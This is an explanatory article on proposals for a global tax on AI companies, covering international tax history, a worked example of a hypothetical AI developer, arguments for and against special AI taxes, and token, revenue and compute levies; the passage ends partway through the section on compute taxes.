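# Proposals for a Global Tax on AI Companies

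## How a company that sells across borders is taxed

A global AI tax is a tax on companies that make or sell artificial intelligence (AI), with the revenue shared by more than one country. Campaigners, economists and legislators have proposed versions of it, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch notes that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. So far the tax exists only as a set of proposals, and people use the phrase to mean any of three things.

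A global AI tax may mean one levy that many states adopt, each writing it into its own law and keeping what it collects. Taxes on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), computing power or AI companies' revenue would fit this description once several countries copied them, but most are still national proposals. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that American progressives, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, were floating plans that ranged from a token tax to a charge on the energy data centres use. Digital services taxes, which take a few per cent of large companies' revenue from certain online services, have spread country by country, and so has Pillar Two, a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals. States that adopt the same AI levy could also agree to set aside part of the revenue for shared purposes. *Breaking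 the Own Resources Deadlock* (Global Redistribution Advocates, 2026) suggests this for new European taxes on luxury goods and large fortunes, with perhaps 15% of the money going to global public goods.

Others mean a new way of dividing the right to tax AI companies' profits among countries. Pillar One, a plan led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich countries), would give some of that right to the countries where customers are. A protocol on cross-border services that governments are negotiating at the United Nations might do the same. In *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, Bajpai (2026) expects the talks to produce final texts in 2027. Neither plan is specific to AI.

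In the most literal sense, a global tax is one that an international body collects. No current proposal quite fits that definition. The closest is a proposed tax on large digital companies to fund the European Union's budget, which Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026) describes, but the EU is only a regional body. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund to spread access to AI, with a target of $3 billion according to the United Nations. No tax would finance that fund, because the options listed in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* rely on voluntary contributions. The windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, is also voluntary.

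### Home countries and market countries

All of these proposals would add to or replace rules that date from the 1920s. The rules exist because most states tax both the income that arises on their territory and the income of their residents (United Nations, 2012), so two countries can tax the same profit when a company sells abroad. A company's home country is the one where it is resident for tax, usually because its headquarters are there. A market country is one where it has customers or users, whether or not it has staff or offices there.

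After the First World War those bills became very large. Carroll (1939), in *Prevention of International Double Taxation and Fiscal Evasion*, recalled that the combined taxes on firms trading abroad often exceeded half their income, and sometimes all of it. Some countries claimed tax from a foreign firm that had only solicited orders there.

The League of Nations, the UN's interwar predecessor, asked four economists to study the problem. Their 1923 report proposed dividing tax according to a person's "economic allegiance", which depended mainly on where wealth originated and where its owner lived. They admitted that exact shares were almost impossible to work out. For countries with developed income taxes, they preferred a simpler rule, under which the country where income arises exempts foreigners and their home country taxes all the income. For businesses with establishments in several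 countries, an addendum instead recommended that states split the profits using sales, physical assets, salaries and similar measures. Amaro and Picciotto (2026), in *Options for a Protocol on Services under the UN Framework Convention*, argue that later writers have overlooked this addendum. It matters because it makes current proposals to divide profits by formula look less novel.

In 1927 a League of Nations committee drafted a treaty that assigned business profits to the country where the business had a "permanent establishment", which covered branches, factories, offices and warehouses but not dealings through an independent broker. Delegates from twenty-seven countries met in Geneva in October 1928. Their tax systems differed widely, and countries with capital to lend disagreed with countries that needed it, so they adopted three model treaties instead of one. More than 3,000 treaties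 between pairs of countries are now based on those models, according to Jogarajan's *The League of Nations and International Tax in the 1930s*.

A tax treaty of this kind mostly restricts a country's taxing rights, meaning its entitlement to tax particular income. India's own law, for instance, covers income that arises through any "business connection" in India, a far broader category than a branch or a factory. But where a treaty and domestic law conflict, the treaty generally prevails, as the United Nations (2011) explains in its model convention. A market country can therefore tax income only if its own law covers that income and its treaties allow the tax.

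### The physical-presence rule

Tax treaties have usually left the country where a foreign company sells little right to tax its business profits. Under the OECD's *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment*, a state "cannot tax the profits" of a foreign enterprise unless the enterprise does business there through a permanent establishment. This is a fixed place of business, meaning premises or equipment at a distinct location, with some degree of permanence, through which the firm operates.

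In the commentary's examples, a regular pitch in a market place can count, but a customer's office does not count just because a salesman keeps visiting it. Machines can be enough without people if the foreign firm operates them itself, which suggests that an AI company running its own data centre in a country could be taxable there. A satellite's "footprint", the area that can receive its signal, is not enough. An AI model that answers questions from servers on another continent looks most like the satellite case.

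In the 1920s, production was mostly physical, and the rule covered most of what a foreign business did. Now a firm can have a very large market in a country with no physical presence there. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, with about 65 million users in Bangladesh and no local office.

Some treaties make exceptions based on the UN's rival model treaty, which gives market countries more taxing rights. About 900 treaties contain its provision for taxing services that continue for six months or so. In August 2026 a UN committee released a new edition that goes further. Its Article 12AA lets the customer's country tax fees for services, up to a rate that each pair of countries negotiates (IBFD, *UN Tax Committee Releases 2025 UN Model Tax Convention*, 2026), even if the foreign seller has no physical presence there (Wildan, *UN Officially Releases UN Model 2025*, 2026). The article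 applies only once two governments put its wording into a treaty. The OECD has kept its own rule, and its latest update only clarified when an employee's home can count as a place of business (OECD, 2025).

Some countries have no tax treaty with the company's home country, as is the case between Kenya and the United States. What Kenya may tax then depends on its own law, but Human Rights Watch found that it still struggles to collect tax from companies based overseas.

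### Subsidiaries, withholding and credits

When a company does open an office abroad, it often sets up a subsidiary, a separate local company that it owns, and the market country can tax the subsidiary's profit. That profit depends on what the subsidiary pays the rest of the group for goods, software or the use of a brand. These internal charges are called transfer prices. Tax authorities generally require the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed. This is workable for steel or coffee but much harder for a unique AI model that no outsider sells. The problem dates back at least to the League of Nations' work on allocating income, which led to a draft convention in 1935 (Picciotto, 1992, *International Business Taxation*).

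A group can exploit this by placing valuable rights in a low-tax country and having its other subsidiaries pay to use them. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of six large American technology companies that earned nearly half their revenue overseas between 2015 and 2024 but booked only 30% of their estimated taxes to foreign governments. Foreign sales may have been less profitable than domestic ones, so the gap alone does not measure profit shifting, but it shows that companies' foreign share of taxes can be well below their foreign share of revenue.

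A market country that cannot tax a foreign seller's profit can sometimes tax the payments made to that seller. Under a withholding tax, the customer withholds a percentage of what it owes the seller and pays it to its own government. Countries have long used such taxes on interest and dividends, and treaties cap the rates. Collection is easy because the government deals with somebody inside its borders. The weakness is that the seller cannot deduct its costs, so a 10% tax on a $100 payment takes $10 whether the seller made $50 on the deal or lost $50. Amaro and Picciotto, who want market countries to tax more, still object that a single rate on gross payments burdens low-margin firms most.

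When both countries tax the same profit, the home country usually reduces or waives its own tax. Some home countries exempt foreign business profits, while others give a credit for the foreign tax, as the United States has done since 1918. With a credit, a company that earns a $100 profit and faces a 15% tax in the market country and a 21% tax at home pays $15 abroad, subtracts it from the $21 it owes at home, and pays the home country the remaining $6. If the foreign rate were 30%, the company would pay $30 abroad and nothing at home, and the home country would not normally refund the extra $9.

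With the credit, a foreign profit tax up to the home country's rate reduces the home country's revenue without raising the company's total tax. Carroll reports that the League's experts disliked the credit in 1925 because tax rises elsewhere could cut into the home country's budget. Credits also generally cover taxes on income, so a company may get none for a tax on its revenue or its tokens and would then pay that tax in addition to its others.

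### Four kinds of tax, and who bears them

A company that pays a tax may pass some or all of it on to customers by raising prices. Economists call the share passed on this way the pass-through, and it varies with the tax base, which is the amount or activity being taxed.

- A profit tax applies to revenue minus costs. The company pays it, and shareholders, workers and customers may each bear a part.
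- A revenue tax takes a percentage of sales before any costs. The company pays this too, but owes it on every sale even in a bad year, which gives it a reason to raise prices.
- Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on consumption. Sellers add it to their prices and hand it over, businesses reclaim what they paid on their purchases, and the final consumer normally bears it.
- An excise is a charge on a particular good, such as fuel or tobacco or, in some proposals, computer chips. The maker or importer usually pays, and buyers may bear much of it through the price.

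The party charged a withholding tax is also not always the one that bears it. The League's economists thought that a borrower would usually bear a tax on interest paid to a foreign lender, because a lender with other options can insist on receiving the full return after tax.

### Where the money in AI arises

AI reaches its users through a chain of companies. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell processors to the operators of data centres. Cloud firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, run many of those centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train and run their models, and sell access by subscription or by the token. Other businesses build the models into their own products and use them in their work.

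Any of these could be the taxpayer. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts American options partly along this chain: data-centre taxes on operators and cloud providers, chip taxes on importers and exporters, product taxes on AI companies and the businesses that buy from them, and automation taxes on employers.

One customer's dollar can count as revenue several times as it moves from the app to the model developer to the cloud firm to the chip maker. Profit is much more concentrated. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia profit from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI.

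Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Its net loss for the period was $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Changes in the value of financing instruments, which have little to do with selling AI, account for $72.4 billion of that loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). That leaves a little over $8 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put the operating loss for the whole of 2025 at more than $8 billion as well. The $518 billion compute bill is so far above the company's yearly revenue that it must cover many years, and much of it will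 become revenue for cloud and chip firms.

### The example company

A hypothetical company that develops AI models makes the different taxes easier to compare. It has revenue of $40 billion and costs of $32 billion, so its profit is $8 billion, a margin of 20%. Customers in Country M, a hypothetical market country, account for 5% of its sales, or $2 billion. The company has no office, staff or servers there. If its margin is the same everywhere, $400 million of its profit comes from those customers.

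Country M has an ordinary tax treaty with the company's home country. Because the company has no permanent establishment in Country M, Country M collects no tax on the $400 million profit from sales there. The home country taxes the whole $8 billion profit at 21% (the American federal rate) and collects $1.68 billion, including $84 million on the profit from Country M.

VAT, by contrast, depends on where the customer is. At a rate of 20%, a little below the 22% that Global Redistribution Advocates give as the European average, Country M could collect $400 million if every customer were a consumer. (It is a coincidence that this equals the $400 million of profit.) If half the sales went to businesses that reclaim their VAT, it would keep $200 million. Country M needs a way to make a foreign seller register and pay. The tax is added to the price, so the money comes from Country M's own residents.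 The company's profit falls only if higher prices reduce its sales.

Even if the company opened an office in Country M, the country might still collect little tax. Suppose the company sets up a subsidiary there to resell its models, and transfer prices leave the subsidiary with a profit of 3% of sales, or $60 million. At a 25% rate, Country M would collect $15 million, compared with $100 million if it taxed the full $400 million profit.

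In another year, the company's sales are the same but its costs rise to $48 billion, so it loses $8 billion. That is about as much as Anthropic's operating loss in 2025, though Anthropic's sales were far smaller. No country collects profit tax for that year, but the VAT does not change. Since many countries let companies set old losses against later profits, the home country may also collect little or no profit tax in the next profitable year.

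| | Profitable year | Loss-making year |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Profit or loss | $8 billion profit | $8 billion loss |
| Sales in Country M | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Home country's profit tax at 21% | $1.68 billion | $0 |
| Country M's profit tax, with no office there | $0 | $0 |
| Country M's VAT at 20%, if all customers are consumers | $400 million | $400 million |

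## The reasons for taxing AI companies internationally, and the objections

Country M buys $2 billion of AI services a year and collects no profit tax on them. It doesn't tax the profits of most other foreign sellers without a local office either, so campaigners need another reason to single out AI companies. They usually give four: AI will reduce tax revenue from wages, its profits will be unusually safe to tax, those profits will be concentrated in a few countries, and the public helped create the technology. Most of these reasons support a national tax as much as an international one.

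### Wages, profits and the tax base

The argument about wages is that tax revenue will fall just as more people need support. This follows if states depend on taxing work, AI moves income from wages to profits, most states tax profits more lightly than wages, and economic growth does not make up the difference.

The least controversial part of the argument for the tax is that government revenue depends on wages. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected the US government to collect $1,826 billion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate income tax. It expected another $2,751 billion from individual income tax, which falls mostly on wages but also on dividends and capital gains.

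Tax rates on labour and profits are harder to compare. The OECD measures tax on wages with the "tax wedge", which is all taxes on labour that workers and employers pay, minus cash benefits, as a share of what the worker costs the employer. For a single worker on the average wage, it averaged 35.1% across member countries in 2025, ranging from zero in Colombia to 52.5% in Belgium (OECD, 2026). The average headline rate on company profits is 21.2% in the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), which cover a much larger group of countries. *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, an essay from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, gives 20.2% for OECD members alone. On these averages, $100 of labour costs yields about $35 in tax and $100 of profit about $21.

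That comparison leaves out the tax that shareholders pay later on dividends and capital gains. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimated American federal rates with those shareholder taxes included. A new investment that earns just enough to cover its funding costs bears a tax of roughly 10%. Profit above that level bears about 28%, which combines the 21% corporate rate with an effective 9% on capital gains. The richest fifth of households, who own most of the capital, pay 25.9% on their total income.

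In the United States, light taxation applies mainly to ordinary returns on new equipment, such as the servers in a data centre. Exceptional profits are already taxed about as heavily as rich people's other income, if the company reports them in the United States. This weakens the case made by campaigners, who tend to argue that AI profits will be both exceptional and lightly taxed. However, large technology companies often pay less. The Windfall Trust puts the worldwide effective tax rate of both Apple and Google at about 15.6%.

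*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a Windfall Trust paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, models how much revenue could be at stake in an average OECD country under six scenarios. Revenue over ten years was roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and 15% lower under the least favourable. Adding fairly modest support for displaced workers raised the worst-case loss to 28%. The paper does not present these results as predictions. It suggests that a displaced worker's pay may become profit that is taxed more lightly, profit that a foreign company earns out of the government's reach, or lower prices, which are not taxed.

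*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, examines scenarios in which AI replaces either 10% of the US workforce or all human labour, and is either owned by monopolists or available to anyone at cost. It finds that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. If monopolists own the AI, most of the lost wages become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. If AI sells at cost, there is little profit to tax, so a tax on AI companies' profits would raise little however countries divided it. Falling prices could reduce federal receipts further.

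Other economists expect growth to outweigh these losses. In a Yale Budget Lab study summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), John Iselin and Ryan Nunn estimate that rapid AI growth could add as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

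Dynan and colleagues found something similar over a longer period. In their harshest scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, the share of people in the labour force falls by 4, and owners of capital receive all the extra income. Federal debt after thirty years is still 49% of GDP lower than CBO projects. If the extra income went to both labour and capital, and was therefore taxed at 25.9%, debt would be 94% of GDP lower. They warn that some of the improvement may be illusory. In their mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 percentage points of debt reduction come from letting public spending grow more slowly than the economy, which politicians have rarely done for long.

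The American projections mostly show a gain that the government would collect only in part, while the Windfall Trust's projections show a possible loss. The methods differ, but geography may explain some of the gap. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, while much of the profit would leave an average OECD country.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that worries about AI eroding the tax base are overblown. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) estimates that labour's share of American income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year to reduce federal revenue, and to about 21% within ten years to keep it down. The share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. A fall to 21% looks implausible, but ITIF's test is easy to pass because it counts the tax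 base as eroded only if revenue falls in dollars. The economy in its model grows by about 4% a year, so revenue could stay flat for a decade and end up a third smaller relative to the economy, even though spending on pensions and health care would rise over that time.

### Whether AI companies earn rents

An economic rent is profit above what a company needs to keep investing and operating. Economists favour taxing rents because the company would have done the same things for less money, so the tax should reduce output only slightly. The Windfall Trust expects AI to produce large rents. Leading models are expensive to train, chips and data centres are scarce, and a company with a good model can serve extra customers cheaply. The Trust thinks each industry could end up with two to ten dominant firms.

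The developers' accounts do not show this yet. Anthropic lost money in the first half of 2026, even excluding paper losses on its financing instruments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a booming business with $441 billion of commitments.

A company can lose money for years and earn rents later, and investors seem to expect this. Losses on financing instruments usually arise when a company's shares rise in value, because securities that convert into those shares then cost more to honour. The largest item in Anthropic's loss was of this kind, so it may reflect optimism about the company's future profits.

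Competition could still remove those profits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI sell rival models, and if they drive prices down to the cost of running the models, customers keep the gains. For now, chip makers and cloud companies make the large profits. A rent tax introduced today would probably collect a good deal from Nvidia and Microsoft and nothing from Anthropic.

High profits may also be the reward for a risk that most investors lost money on, rather than rent. Suppose that developing a model costs $10 billion and has a one-in-five chance of earning $60 billion. The average return is $12 billion, so the investment is worth making. The winner then reports $50 billion of profit, which looks like rent. If the government takes 30% of that profit, the winner keeps $45 billion of its earnings and the average return falls to $9 billion, less than the model cost to develop. If the government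 also refunds 30% of what the losers spent, the average return is $11.4 billion and the investment is still worth making. Most countries only let companies set losses against later profits, which doesn't help a company that goes bankrupt. A rent tax on AI companies would therefore avoid discouraging investment, as its supporters hope, only if it gave more relief for losses than most tax systems do.

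### Profits in a few countries, users in many

AI companies report most of their profit in a few countries, while their customers and the workers they may displace live in many. Campaigners conclude that the countries where these people live should get a share of the tax. This is the only one of the main arguments that concerns other countries from the start.

The Windfall Trust gives the example of Google, which pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns more than half of its revenue in other countries.

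This shows that tax does not follow customers, which nobody disputes, but it is less clear that tax should follow them. Google does much of its research and engineering in the United States, so a large American share of its profit is reasonable if profit belongs where the work happens. Countries that import cars normally charge customs duty and VAT on the cars rather than taxing the foreign carmaker's profit.

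Job displacement does not obviously change this. The United States lost between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition from 2000 to 2007, according to research that Dynan and colleagues cite, and nobody thought these losses entitled it to tax the profits of factories in China. Campaigners could answer that the old rules were wrong then too. That position would be consistent, but the argument would then be about trade in general, with AI as a pressing example.

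Campaigners have a better case on tax havens. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, notes that six large American technology companies paid a disproportionate share of their foreign taxes to havens. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* also show signs of a mismatch between where multinationals report profit and where they operate. The mismatch is below its earlier peaks but much larger in "investment hubs" than elsewhere. Profit reported in a haven reflects neither the work of a company's engineers nor the spending of its customers, so arguments for the home country's share do not apply to it.

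Poorer countries have reason to care about this because they tend to get a larger share of their revenue from companies. Corporate tax provided an average of 17.3% of tax revenue across the 135 jurisdictions in the OECD's figures for 2023, compared with about 12% in developed countries, according to the Windfall Trust. This revenue has grown under the existing rules. In low-income jurisdictions it rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, close to the 3.6% in rich ones. These totals include mines, banks and every other kind of business, so they are weak evidence about digital companies.

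### Public research and humanity's writing

One argument for the tax is that everybody helped to create AI, so everybody should share in the profits. Developers train their models on text, images and code produced by other people, most of whom received nothing, and they build on decades of publicly funded research. The Windfall Trust includes public investment and "collective human knowledge" among the contributions that deserve compensation. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call the public a co-owner of AI and consider a tax the best way to secure that status.

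The premises are mostly true, but they also apply to many other industries. Drug companies rely on public research, and every business relies on what its staff learned at school. Companies usually repay that debt through general taxes. AI companies use other people's work more directly, since a model can reproduce an author's style or replace a translator whose work helped train it. But this gives the strongest claim to particular authors and translators, who might prefer copyright payments to a tax that goes to the treasury.

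It is also unclear which public has the claim. American supporters often mean Americans. The writer Noah Smith, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, thinks voters might warm to the idea of all Americans owning part of the AI "that their nation created". But if the claim comes from humanity's writing, Bangladesh has one too. Dividing the money by contribution would probably favour rich countries, which publish the most, so helping poor countries would require a different rule, such as population or need. The argument also gives no basis for deciding how large the tax should be. It is a better reason to share revenue widely once a tax exists than to choose any particular tax.

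### The case against a special tax

Opponents of a special tax mostly accept that AI companies should pay tax like anyone else. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, doubts that AI will displace workers too quickly for the country to cope. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, which generally favours low and simple taxes, thinks AI has so far made employees more productive without replacing them.

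American tax receipts for 2026 support those who doubt that AI is already moving a lot of income from wages to profits. Such a shift should weaken receipts from taxes on wages and increase those from corporate tax. But CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) found that individual income and payroll tax receipts rose in the first eight months of the fiscal year, while corporate tax receipts fell. Receipts for the whole year reached a record $5.40 trillion, 3% more than the year before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). This is a crude test, since receipts also depend on tax law and on how much companies deduct for investment.

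The evidence on young workers is more worrying. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to follow people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, in a study that appears in the Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*. After generative AI spread, these workers' employment fell by 16% relative to other workers, which does not mean that 16% of their jobs disappeared. The cause is disputed, and the Tax Foundation sees only weak evidence that AI is the main one. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood write in a Brookings article that recent poor job figures may be related to AI, but that this is not yet clear.

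A commentary in Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, also describes a slump in entry-level hiring in some industries. The slump might push 4 to 5 million young people into worse jobs or none. The cost could use up 15% to 40% of new tax revenue, depending on how displacement develops. But people at the start of their careers pay relatively little tax. Price and Suresh are more concerned about highly paid office jobs, and tax receipts show no sign of losses there so far.

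Ieong and colleagues reply that waiting for proof is dangerous, because a government that does nothing until mass displacement arrives may have only drastic options left, such as austerity, inflation or default. This is a good reason to prepare, for instance by relying less on wages for revenue, but a weaker reason to tax AI companies now, when it is uncertain which of them will have profits to tax.

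Holtz-Eakin also objects that ordinary taxes can still reach income and spending despite AI: "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them." The Tax Foundation noted in Fortune (2026) that investors may owe capital gains tax when they sell AI shares, and that property tax on data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower residents' tax burdens in 2025. Bray would extend VAT to digital services that it does not yet cover.

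Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor and co-author of the article on co-ownership, answers that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinationals. Iselin is less sweeping, but says in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that without big changes to capital taxes the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". Holtz-Eakin himself does not expect Congress to raise capital gains tax. His objection is persuasive for the United States, where existing taxes could raise most of the revenue if politicians were willing to increase them. It is less persuasive for Country M, which has no data centres or AI shareholders to tax and whose own residents would pay any VAT it charged.

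Daniel Goff, Microsoft's head of tax, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Directors Say Talks to Tax Artificial Intelligence Are Premature* (2026) that "throughout time, we haven't actually had special taxes for efficiency," and gave tractors and bulldozers as examples. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, sees mistakes in that history that governments should not repeat. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, many former operators had worse-paid jobs or had stopped working, according to research that Dynan and colleagues cite. But other people found new work, labour's share of income held up, and a tax on telephone switches would have been a poor way to help the operators. Goff's comparison works less well across borders, because a country can charge duty on imported tractors when they arrive but has no such simple way to tax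 a model running abroad.

The harm to investment is probably the most serious objection. Bray argues that an excise on AI would hurt innovation and that customers would end up paying it. ITIF makes a similar point about higher taxes on capital, which reduce the return on data centres, equipment and research. Dynan and colleagues, who are more open to such taxes, accept that they would reduce saving, investment and growth. A well-designed tax on rents would do less damage, but only if rents exist and governments can identify them. Taxing only AI companies also means deciding what counts as one, which is hard when almost every large firm uses the technology. Dynan and colleagues call this a "daunting challenge".

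### What other countries add

The United States could act on most of these arguments alone, by raising its corporate tax rate or by taxing new data centres more heavily. It would want other governments to join mainly because capital can move abroad. Dynan and colleagues expect that, without coordination, a higher tax on capital would raise less revenue and do more harm to growth. The Windfall Trust favours a global corporate tax partly because companies shift profits abroad. It cites estimates that they shift about 40% of their profits and that this costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year.

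This argument supports many countries raising taxes together, with each keeping what it collects, and Country M would gain little from that. Country M needs a taxing right, which depends on the arguments about location and common heritage. As the Windfall Trust acknowledges, giving market countries a larger share would not change the total tax, so any revenue Country M gained would come from other governments.

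The gain might also be smaller than campaigners expect. Suppose employers in Country M cut $100 million of labour costs and pay the example company $60 million for AI to do the work, and the workers do not find other jobs. At the OECD's average tax wedge, the government loses about $35 million. The employers' profits rise by $40 million, and a 25% tax on that increase brings back $10 million. This leaves a gap of $25 million, before any unemployment benefits. The example company has a 20% margin, so it makes $12 million of profit on the sale. If Country M could tax all of that profit at 25%, it would collect $3 million.

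At a margin of 80%, the company would make $48 million in profit on the same sale and Country M would collect $12 million in tax, nearly half of the gap. A taxing right over AI companies would therefore replace little of the lost wage tax revenue at today's margins, but it could replace much more if those companies came to earn large rents.

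## Taxing tokens, computing power, revenue or shares

A profit tax raises little from an AI company with thin margins and nothing from one that loses money. Many proposals therefore tax the tokens an AI company processes, the computing power it uses, its sales or its own shares, which exist whether or not it makes a profit. Ramzanali counts 34 ways to tax AI in the United States, from water fees to robotaxi taxes, and Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) also surveys the options.

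### Tokens

Tokens look convenient to tax because developers already count them. Business customers often pay by the million tokens, so the seller has a record of each sale. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a surcharge at the point of sale, partly because it taxes value where people use AI rather than where the servers are. This would suit Country M, which has customers but no servers. Most tax treaties restrict taxes on income, so the physical-presence rule would probably not stop Country M from taxing tokens. Country M would still have to make foreign sellers register and report their sales, as it does for VAT.

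Some proposals charge a fixed amount per token. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, partly to push developers towards efficiency, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" they process, with the money going to a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund). Bloomberg Government points out that he did not name the fraction. If the unit is a token, a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000 per million tokens, whereas Cuban's limit is equivalent to one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

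A fixed charge also raises the price of cheap models by a much larger percentage than that of expensive ones. A charge of $0.10 per million tokens doubles the price of a model that sells for $0.10 per million, but adds only 0.4% to the price of one that sells for $25. Cheap models tend to do routine work such as sorting emails, while expensive ones are more likely to compete with lawyers and programmers. The tax would therefore cause the smallest percentage price increase for the AI that threatens the best-paid jobs.

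The charge also takes a larger share of sales as prices fall. If the example company sells its tokens for an average of $5 per million, customers in Country M buy 400 trillion tokens a year for their $2 billion. A charge of $0.10 per million raises $40 million, or 2% of sales. If competition then cuts the price to $0.50 and customers use ten times as many tokens, sales stay at $2 billion but the tax rises to $400 million, which equals the company's entire profit from Country M at a 20% margin. To prevent this, legislators would have to keep cutting the charge as prices fell.

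Taxing a percentage of the tokens' value avoids the problem. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, took this approach in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which he introduced in August with two colleagues. As Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, large AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

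In practice this token tax would mostly be a revenue tax. If tokens are worth what customers pay for them, 3% of revenue always exceeds 2% of token value. The token calculation would apply only when a company processes tokens worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen if it gives its model away or uses it mostly in its own business. The bill uses the tokens' "fair market value", according to PRIA's summary of its terms, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Free tokens have no price, so tax officials would have to estimate that value, much as they do for transfer prices.

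Linking the tax rate to unemployment is appealing because the tax would grow if AI destroyed jobs on a large scale. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and AI companies would then face a higher rate for job losses they did not cause.

### What counts as a token

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the critic of special AI taxes, told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." Tokens are hard to define as a tax base because each developer decides how its models split text. One model may turn a page into 500 tokens and another into 700. If the charge per token were fixed, a developer could reduce its tax by switching to larger tokens. According to Puresource News, an earlier version of Casar's plan would have taxed tokens and computing power together so that companies could not gain by manipulating the token count.

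A law would also have to specify which tokens to count. Many models generate long reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. Some process images or sound, which developers convert into tokens in different ways.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a different unit in September 2026. His bill would tax digital advertising, the "excess profits" of AI firms and the use of AI, measured by the data it generates, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) thought it odd that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A kilobyte is the same size at every company, but 10 kilobytes hold about 10,000 characters of English text, while a single picture can easily take up 100 units. Compressing the picture would reduce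 the tax. Text in Hindi or Thai would be taxed more than English text of the same length, because computers usually store each character in three bytes instead of one.

A tax set as a percentage of the sale price avoids most of these difficulties, since the seller knows what the customer paid. It also removes the main reason to count tokens.

### Models that users run themselves

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anybody with suitable computers can download such an open-weight model and run it. A company that does this buys no tokens, and the developer earns no revenue from its use, so a tax at the point of sale would not apply.

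Casar's bill would close part of this gap by taxing the company that deploys the model. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, states that the company would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to establish why the company adopted the model. A firm could say it did so to help its staff, then cut jobs a year later.

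The gap matters less when another company hosts the model. Many firms would rather pay a cloud provider to run an open-weight model than buy their own chips, and a government can tax the provider's sale like any other. A low rate also gives customers little reason to switch. A bank that spends $10 million a year on the example company's models would save $300,000 by avoiding a 3% tax. That would hardly pay for a couple of engineers to run its own models. A fixed charge that doubled the price of cheap tokens would give customers a much stronger reason to switch.

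### Computing power

Supporters of a compute tax, a levy on the computing power behind AI, stress that it targets physical things. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) calls energy, chips and computing time the most practical targets. The data-centre operator or chip buyer would usually pay the tax and pass on at least part of the cost to developers such as the example company.

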